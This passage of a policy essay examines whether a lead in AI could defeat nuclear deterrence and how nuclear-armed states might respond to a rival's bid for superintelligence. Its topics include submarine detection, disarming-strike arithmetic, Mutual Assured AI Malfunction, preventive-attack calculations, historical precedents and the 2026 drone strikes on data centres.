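The bomb was also too destructive for most disputes. Killing the population of Moscow would have been wildly out of proportion to the closing of a road in Germany, and Stalin could guess that Truman would not do it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American leaders never adopted the idea. A country that led in AI would have more options. It could disable one port or one bank and then wait for an answer. Smaller threats are easier to believe, so this problem would probably restrain that country less than it restrained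 Truman.

Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviets tested it in 1949, though American intelligence had thought 1953 more likely. A lead in AI is also vulnerable to spying, since a model's weights are easier to copy than a bomb. But Soviet scientists who had the design still needed uranium and reactors, which took years to obtain, and a country that stole a model's weights would similarly need enough advanced chips to use them.

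Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system could help design the next one, so a lead in AI could grow. The American lead in 1949 came from ordinary work by people, and Soviet scientists could catch up by doing the same work. If research does accelerate tenfold and keeps accelerating, the years after 1945 are a poor guide to how quickly a rival would close the gap.

Truman could not impose his will on the Soviet Union even during the four years when only the United States had atomic weapons. A country that leads in AI would face rivals with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads.

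### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, and the state would set the terms on which its rivals survived.

Their examples of weapons for the lower level are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and better drones. For a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down whatever a rival fired back.

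Only a strategic monopoly would be a full decisive strategic advantage, because only a monopoly would let the leader impose its will on every rival. Writers on AI and world power often switch between strategic monopoly and subnuclear dominance without saying so. Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", phrases that Katzke and Futerman quote as reasons for China and Russia to worry. The United States came close to subnuclear dominance in 1991, when it and its allies defeated Iraq's large army within weeks. But it could not stop North Korea from building a bomb in the following years, and it has never been able to give orders to Russia.

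Subnuclear dominance is by far the easier of the two to imagine. The leader would need better hacking tools, enough chips to run them at scale, and better software for weapons it mostly owns already. The United States leads China in the first two. A year or two of faster research could plausibly widen both leads, provided Chinese spies didn't obtain the model weights and Chinese companies couldn't match the pace.

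Which level the leader reached might make little difference to most of the world, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The leader could disable the power grid, banks and air force of a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally, and that country could not threaten comparable harm in return. Russia and China could still threaten to retaliate with their missiles, unless AI could neutralize those too.

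## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as Russia and China have this capability, the United States cannot safely invade them or force them to give up anything they consider vital, even if it leads in AI. The United States' own second-strike capability protects it in the same way if China takes the lead.

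James Fearon explains why in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's whole population. A country with nuclear missiles can make that threat without defeating the army, so size matters much less. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

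Governments protect their nuclear forces by hiding them, hardening them and keeping several kinds. The United States has bombers, submarines and missiles in silos. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. The networks that carry launch orders have many backups, and the American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some command bunkers in the United States, Russia and China are 700 metres down in solid rock.

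An attacker could try to destroy its victim's nuclear weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever the victim fires back. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examine all three in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They conclude that deterrence will probably survive but that trying to preserve it could be dangerous.

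### Tracking submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound carries far. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a moving submarine's wake. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks large satellite constellations could expose submarines this way. But in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale accepts that satellites would provide only glimpses, and that following a submarine continuously would take underwater drones. An attacker would need enormous numbers of these drones,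 including some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

Recent research suggests that missile submarines will probably remain hard to find, although in 2020 Australia's National Security College warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the new technology to protect these submarines more than it threatens them.

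Such forecasts could be wrong if AI greatly accelerates research. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which undersea sensing improves ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 it would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and sensors still need slow trials at sea, but navies are now buying submarines that they expect to use for decades.

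A navy can cheaply confuse forces hunting its submarines by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also keep its submarines in guarded waters near home, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could follow.

### Finding mobile missiles

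AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, and there are plenty of parade pictures for training AI to recognize the trucks. An attacker can bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so it does not need an exact location. If AI shrinks that area, the attacker needs fewer warheads.

The attacker still has to find every truck deep inside enemy territory and know where each one is when the warheads land. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away after half an hour, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. If the attacker loses sight of a truck when it launches its missiles, the truck could be on any road within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres.

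The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, move under cloud and use the radio less. None of this requires advanced AI. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding by generating more convincing deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

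Mobile missiles are much less safe when nobody expects an attack. Russia and China keep most of their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, and satellites can locate the garrisons. Sending the trucks out solves this problem, but during a crisis the other side may mistake it for preparation to fire.

### Disabling command networks

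Hacking is the threat closest to what AI can already do. An attacker might blind early-warning systems or block launch orders. To do so reliably, it would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the defender might discover the intrusion. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

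A successful hack might only delay a launch, since the missiles would still exist. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

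The simplest protection is to keep nuclear networks physically separate from all others. For radio messages, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Encryption looks less dependable since OpenAI and Anthropic announced the weaknesses they had found, although nobody has said publicly whether those affect any nuclear network. The printed codes are safer because no computer, however intelligent, can find a pattern in them if the sender and receiver keep them secret and use each one only once.

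### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A near-perfect defence would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads and hit them, all within about half an hour. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors for this job, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If the misses are independent, firing four interceptors at one warhead stops it 96% of the time. At that rate, the whole stock is enough for 11 warheads, far fewer than one submarine can carry.

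Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But they circle the Earth, so at any given moment most of them are too far away to reach the missile. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) uses the "absentee ratio" to calculate how many interceptors a country needs in orbit to have enough within reach. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong essay, reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. An enemy can greatly increase the number needed by firing many missiles from one area at the same time.

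AI might make interceptors cheaper and better at recognising decoys, but decoys are cheap too. Countries can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a coast, and Fearon points out that smugglers who bring in drugs could bring in a small nuclear bomb. A hidden bomb would be a risky deterrent, since its owner could lose control of it and its discovery might start a war.

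### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets, and success or failure against one has no effect on the others. If the chance of destroying each target is *p*, the chance of destroying all of them is *p*¹⁰⁰.

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, about five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6%. At 99%, about one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs about 99.95% success against each target, or one failure in 2,000 attempts.

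No government could measure its success rate that precisely, because it can't rehearse the attack. If officials believe the rate is 99.95% and it is really 99%, their chance of destroying everything is 37% instead of 95%.

Strategists disagree about how much five surviving missiles matter. Most academic theorists think any substantial retaliation would make the attack pointless. US policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader at peace would be unlikely to accept either loss, but one convinced that nuclear war was about to start anyway might.

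Missile defence can also make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and each surviving target fires one warhead. Defences that stop 90% of warheads would raise the chance that none gets through from 0.6% to 61%. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence essential to the scheme, although a single surviving submarine could fire enough warheads to make that chance much lower.

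The calculation also assumes that the targets fail independently, but a single breakthrough could make them fail together. For example, all 100 launchers might depend on the same software, and an attacker might have a 60% chance of disabling all of them through one flaw. If that doesn't work, the attacker destroys each launcher with 95% probability, as before. The overall chance of eliminating any given launcher is then 98%. If the launchers failed independently, the attacker would have a 13% chance of eliminating all 100. The actual chance is slightly over 60%, because the flaw could disable them all at once.

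Something like this happened to the Soviet navy during the Cold War. Experts assumed that the oceans hid everyone's missile submarines, but Cote (2019) explains that they hid only the American ones, because the US Navy had secretly learned to track the Soviet fleet by its sound. According to Winter-Levy, the Americans still could never destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack, partly because finding submarines didn't help them destroy missiles on land. Keeping several kinds of weapon, with different software and different ways of receiving orders, is the best protection against a single breakthrough.

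### Whether countermeasures could keep up

Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against superintelligence. He begins with what no intelligence could do:

- It could not break the laws of physics.
- It could not predict a coin toss in a private room, so commanders can make their movements unpredictable by choosing at random.
- It could not reliably forecast a unique event that depended on thousands of uncertain steps.
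- It could not skip the slow work of building weapons and training people to use them.

A disarming attack would face all of these limits, while the defender only has to keep the attacker uncertain. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks that would create problems far beyond nuclear weapons. Geist even argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming attack may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

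Pimpale expects deterrence to erode because AI will make defence cheaper. A country that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses a spending race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. He expects AI to automate design, testing and paperwork, cutting military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that have always been too expensive.

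Pimpale's own evidence makes a tenfold saving look optimistic. Research and administration made up about half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies he examined. Even if AI eliminated that spending, total costs would fall only to between a half and a third of what they were. Reaching a tenth would require large savings in manufacturing and components. He thinks these are possible because some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

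Time is another difficulty. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals. China currently trails by six or seven months, so unless the gap grew, it would get similar savings long before the United States had finished building. China would also see the United States launching the satellites.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a conclusion between the two. It holds that nuclear weapons give a country time, which is useful only if the country can use AI to strengthen its forces. Winter-Levy similarly says the result depends on whether a country can turn AI into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. A sudden improvement in analyzing intelligence already collected would be especially dangerous, because rivals might not notice it.

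Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead of months. It would be weaker if the lead grew to several years, because countermeasures that are physically possible can still arrive too late.

### Large and small arsenals

The number of separate targets matters more than the number of warheads, because an attacker that finds a submarine destroys everything on board.

| Attacker's performance | Chance of total success: 10 targets | 100 targets | 400 targets |
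|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 95% of targets | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| Destroys 99% of targets | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| Destroys 95%, then stops 90% of surviving missiles | 95% | 61% | 13% |

The last row, which assumes one warhead for each surviving target, shows why a defence that would be hopeless against Russia could seriously threaten North Korea. North Korea's best protection is that even a 5% or 10% chance of losing Seoul or Los Angeles is a terrible risk to take unless survival is at stake.

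Britain has a small arsenal and normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so in a surprise attack its entire ability to retaliate could depend on that submarine staying hidden. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would be much worse for Britain than for Russia, which also has missiles on land. But Britain has nuclear-armed allies, and an attacker would have to consider their weapons as well.

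*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as harder for the United States to overcome than Russia, even though China has only about 600 warheads. China has its own AI industry and could improve its forces as the threat developed. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will decline until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. The Soviet collapse is a doubtful precedent for defeating deterrence, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

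### The danger of a mistaken belief

A country can start a nuclear war because it wrongly thinks its weapons are vulnerable. Suppose its radar shows an incoming attack, and its leaders have minutes to decide whether to fire. They think there is a 10% chance that the attack is real. If they are confident that many of their missiles would survive, they can wait. If they believe a rival's AI has located all of them, perhaps only because the rival boasted that it had, waiting carries a 10% chance of losing the whole arsenal, and firing carries a 90% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

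If the rival thinks the frightened country may fire early, it has a reason to fire even earlier. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear in a crisis is more likely than a planned attack by a leader who trusts an AI's assurance of success.

Ordinary military operations could trigger the same fear. Acton (2018) warns that the United States might attack a Russian early-warning radar in a conventional war to protect American satellites, and that Russia could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. A Russian general who believed that AI could disable the rest of the network would be more likely to make that mistake.

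Computers can also make the fear seem more justified than it is. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a program the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American first strike. A modern AI system could produce a far more persuasive assessment from equally poor evidence. Horowitz (2026) expects governments to use AI in riskier ways in their nuclear forces when they are less confident that they could retaliate, so the countries most afraid of AI may rely on it most.

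Governments would find it difficult to reassure each other even if no country could disarm another. Washington could let Chinese inspectors count its interceptors, but it could hardly prove that its AI had not found China's submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry that frightened governments will let lower-ranking officers launch missiles and remove steps that slow a launch. They think accidents are especially likely in countries such as India and Pakistan, which have less money and experience to manage these changes.

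## How nuclear-armed states would respond to a rival's bid for dominance

A government that feared a rival's AI might soon defeat its nuclear deterrent could sabotage the rival's AI project, go to war to stop it, build up its own strength, or hold off and negotiate. Researchers have predicted each of these responses. They disagree mostly about how clearly a government would see the danger and how much risk it would accept to remove it.

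### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before it got close to superintelligence. They argue that the superpower would be in danger either way, because a rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, the system might kill everyone. They also argue that a rival that expected sabotage would not try to build superintelligence. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both.

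They arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage. Spies read developers' messages and get into their phones and offices.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders steal model weights, tamper with a training run, or make chips fail more often than usual.
3. Open cyberattacks. The attacker deletes code, or shuts down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
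4. Physical attacks. Missiles or drones hit data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower steps would usually be enough. Training runs give unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, so a developer might attribute a sabotaged run's failure to bad luck. They also think developers have no good way to protect a frontier data centre from a physical attack. One above ground is exposed to hypersonic missiles, while an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and spies could sabotage it during construction.

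Sabotage that nobody notices can slow a project, but it can't deter anyone. A rival will only hold back if it knows in advance that an attack is likely. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on some rules while they still can:

- Say which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each working at 100 times human speed.
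- Prepare better cyberattacks, so that nobody has to use missiles.
- Build large data centres far from cities.
- Leave those data centres exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences for a similar reason, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.
- Let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.
- Keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists.

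They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. It is meant to give governments time to agree on how to check each other's work.

### Why the threat might fail

Most critics accept that governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival but doubt that the result would be stable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable and everyone knows what the response will be, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A country could therefore reach superintelligence without doing anything its rivals had agreed to punish.

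Rivals may not be able to see those steps either, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Even with inside access at Anthropic, METR's researchers could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR could not publish, but it would still have to interpret them and then persuade a president to risk war over that interpretation.

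The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised further objections to MAIM in 2025, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. He also says that if each government had promised to attack on ambiguous evidence, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

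Another RAND objection is that a government that gives in to the threat and halts its project is certain to lose it, whereas a government that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. Carrying on therefore looks like the better choice unless the attacker can do harm beyond the project itself.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, also doubts that sabotage could delay a project for long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states can't be expected to do nothing, but argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

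In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered these critics. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone had heard of MAIM. They reply to particular objections as follows:

- Deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the US power grid to find out where the line is.
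- Abecassis fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Most projections say months to years, which would leave time to act.
- MAIM does not need to identify a saboteur afterwards, because the fear of losing the project deters by itself.
- A determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project. That would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

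The reply is convincing on red lines, because governments have lived with vague nuclear threats for decades. It is also fair to say that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the temptation to sabotage, but this makes MAIM more a description of the danger than a remedy for it.

The reply on incentives is less successful. Forcing a rival to spend more on security is useful, but a government that expects to rule the world will probably pay. To make it stop, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of a training run, at the top of the escalation ladder. A nuclear-armed rival is least likely to believe threats that severe. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

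MAIM therefore seems likely to describe what intelligence agencies will do, and less likely to stop a government that badly wants superintelligence.

### When a preventive attack would make sense

Katzke and Futerman expect the danger to go beyond sabotage. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this. If both beliefs are correct, they argue, China and Russia would have good reason to attack before the United States finished. Those countries might gamble that a limited attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, would not lead to full nuclear war.

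They consider three ways for Washington to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then Washington would have nobody to race. It might keep its progress secret, but a project this large would show up in its use of electricity, chips and researchers. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, but that would require the race to be very close, and then neither side could slow down for safety without risking falling behind.

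If Chinese spies can steal the American model, Beijing has less reason to bomb the data centre. Better protection for model weights, one of the strongest reasons for a government takeover, could therefore make an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game don't risk their lives by going to war.

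Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start such a war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme, and a government is unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun in the rival's leading models. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

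A simple calculation shows what divides these writers. Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, and *d* the chance that the rival would otherwise subjugate the attacker, at a cost of *D*. The attack adds a chance *w* of nuclear war, which would cost *W*. Attacking lowers the expected cost of subjugation by *s* × *d* × *D* and raises the expected cost of war by *w* × *W*. A government that cared only about these costs would attack if

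*s* × *d* × *D* > *w* × *W*

Suppose the attack has a 40% chance of success, the chance of subjugation is 50%, and subjugation would be half as bad as nuclear war. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × *W* = 0.1*W*, so the government would attack only if it estimated that the added chance of nuclear war was below 10%.

| What the threatened government believes | *s* | *d* | *D* compared with *W* | Attacks if *w* is below |
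|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 40% | 50% | Half | 10% |
| The rival would soon rebuild | 20% | 50% | Half | 5% |
| It has serious doubts about the threat | 40% | 12.5% | Half | 2.5% |
| An intelligence explosion has visibly begun | 40% | 90% | Half | 18% |
| Subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war | 40% | 50% | Equal | 20% |

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes three doubts China might have: whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy China's independence. If each answer has a 50% chance of being yes and the three are independent, the chance that all are yes is one in eight, or 12.5%.

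Few leaders would think a missile strike on American or Chinese soil carried only a 2.5% risk of nuclear war, so ordinary uncertainty is enough to rule out most preventive attacks. But leaders sometimes accept much higher risks. President Kennedy later put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. He had also chosen a naval blockade over the air strikes some advisers wanted, because it seemed less likely to start a war.

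The same reasoning favours sabotage over missiles. Suppose a cyberattack has a 20% chance of success and adds one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war. With the other figures as in the first row, its expected gain is 0.05*W* and its expected loss is 0.01*W*, so it is worth doing. A missile strike with a 40% chance of success and a 10% risk of nuclear war only breaks even. But either attack may need repeating, which raises the total risk. Five strikes that each carried a 5% risk of nuclear war would carry a combined risk of about 23%.

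The calculation leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the country will catch up on its own and the deaths in a war that stays conventional. Nobody can estimate *w* to the nearest 10%. The calculation is more useful for finding out which beliefs matter than for predicting what a president would do.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That seems plausible, because a government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it to make the attack more effective. If so, the greater danger may come from the country in the lead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop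 China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first.

### Adapting to a rival's lead

A government can also try to make the rival's lead matter less. It could add missile launchers, which would make it harder for an attacker to destroy them all. If an attacker destroys each target with 99% probability, going from 100 targets to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37% to 13%. But new launchers take years to build. Orders to launch sooner cost almost nothing and take effect at once, so a frightened government might start with those, even though they make accidental war more likely.

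Stealing the rival's model would be cheaper than building a rival programme, which requires far more chips than most nuclear-armed states have. Only China and the United States could plausibly build one alone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could announce that they had hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they had, so that a thief could never fully trust a stolen model. A thief might still use it for research, where people can check the results.

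Mazarr thinks states will be able to adapt because superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. A model might be far better than people at hacking and still be poor at strategy, and many of its discoveries would take years to turn into products. No government would then face a single moment when it had to act or lose. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse, hide and defend their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

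This contradicts the advice to leave data centres exposed. Protecting them is sensible if progress will be gradual, as Mazarr expects, but if a sudden leap is possible, a rival might see a hardened data centre as proof that somebody was about to attempt one. The evidence on speed so far favours Mazarr, since a doubling in the pace of research falls far short of an intelligence explosion, although the early stages of an explosion would look much the same.

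### Doing nothing, or bargaining

Governments may fail to respond because they don't believe the warnings, or because every response looks worse than waiting. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if their own programme were close behind. Training AI is also normal and legal, while bombing another country's computers is not, so leaders who wanted to attack would have to overcome their own generals' and diplomats' sense of what is acceptable.

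Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. That view could change quickly, but a government that holds it has no reason to attack.

A worried government could still try to bargain. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A believable promise from Washington not to threaten China's survival would help, but Patell and Guest explain why making one would be difficult. A country that expected to dominate the world could make the promise and then break it once it was strong enough. Even a sincere president could change his mind or lose an election.

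But the promise doesn't have to be perfect to help. On the figures above, lowering Beijing's estimate of *d* from 50% to 25% would cut the risk of nuclear war it would accept from 10% to 5%. Partial reassurance might therefore prevent an attack if the decision was close, though it would do little to dissuade a government already sure that it was about to lose its independence.

### How governments reacted to rivals' atomic bombs

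After Hiroshima, Stalin had reason to fear a rival's monopoly on a decisive weapon, and he responded by building his own bomb rather than attacking the United States. Two weeks after the bombing, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme that drew heavily on stolen designs. He also kept an army in central Europe that could threaten America's allies, and strengthened his air defences. In public he played down the bomb, telling a journalist in 1946 that it was meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

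This is the best historical support for adaptation, but Stalin had few alternatives. The Soviet Union had no bomber that could reach the American bomb factories and return, and it was recovering from a war that had killed more than 20 million of its people. China today could at least try to disable an American data centre, if not with a missile then by hacking it.

In the early 1960s, the United States considered ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite these deliberations as evidence that fear of a rival's rise can lead a state to consider extreme measures. Officials studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963, President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather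 let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month.

The United States did not attack China's nuclear program, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. This was partly because a State Department study had found that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk, which means *d* was low in the calculation. American intelligence was also poor. In August 1964 analysts thought China's first test would probably not come until after the end of the year, and when it came they were surprised that the bomb used uranium instead of plutonium. Anyone planning to attack an AI project would face similar uncertainty about a target much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

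In 1969 the Soviet Union was fighting China along their border and considered attacking its nuclear sites. China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials asked Americans how Washington would react. Beijing put its forces on alert and moved leaders out of the capital. The threat of a preventive attack led China to agree to border talks, but China kept building nuclear weapons, and the threat also brought the two countries closer to an accidental war.

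Governments have been much more willing to attack countries without nuclear weapons than countries with them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. After the 1981 attack, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Sabotage has had limited results. Stuxnet, the malware that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme.

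This record suggests that nuclear-armed rivals mostly adapt, that they discuss preventive attacks more often than they carry them out, and that covert sabotage delays a programme without ending it. The precedents would be less useful if a government came to believe that AI could take away its ability to retaliate, because no rival's bomb ever threatened that ability so directly.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

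In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most people considered missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. Less than a year later, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's main internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that Ukraine also hit Russia's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga.

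These attacks did lasting damage. Fire-suppression systems soaked equipment that the drones had missed, and in September Amazon said it still could not restore data held only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Most of its customers had moved their work elsewhere. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American chips that Russia will struggle to replace.

Cheap drones can disable a data centre, so the physical attacks described in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are feasible. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, did this to Russia, and Russia did not answer with a nuclear strike. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, as were Iran and the United States, and none of the attackers was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. A Chinese drone attack on a data centre in Tennessee in peacetime would be a far bigger step. A large training run would be harder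 to move than the work of Amazon's customers, because few sites have enough chips.

### What each country might do

Apart from the United States, eight countries have nuclear weapons. None of them has publicly threatened to attack a data centre to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The middle column of the table gives their declared nuclear policies, and the last column is inferred from those policies, their past conduct and their resources.

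| Country | Stated nuclear policy | Likely response to a rival's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | May strike first if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or if an attack on key sites would disrupt its ability to retaliate | Theft and covert sabotage, backed by nuclear threats |
| China | Will not strike first | Its own programme, espionage and a larger arsenal |
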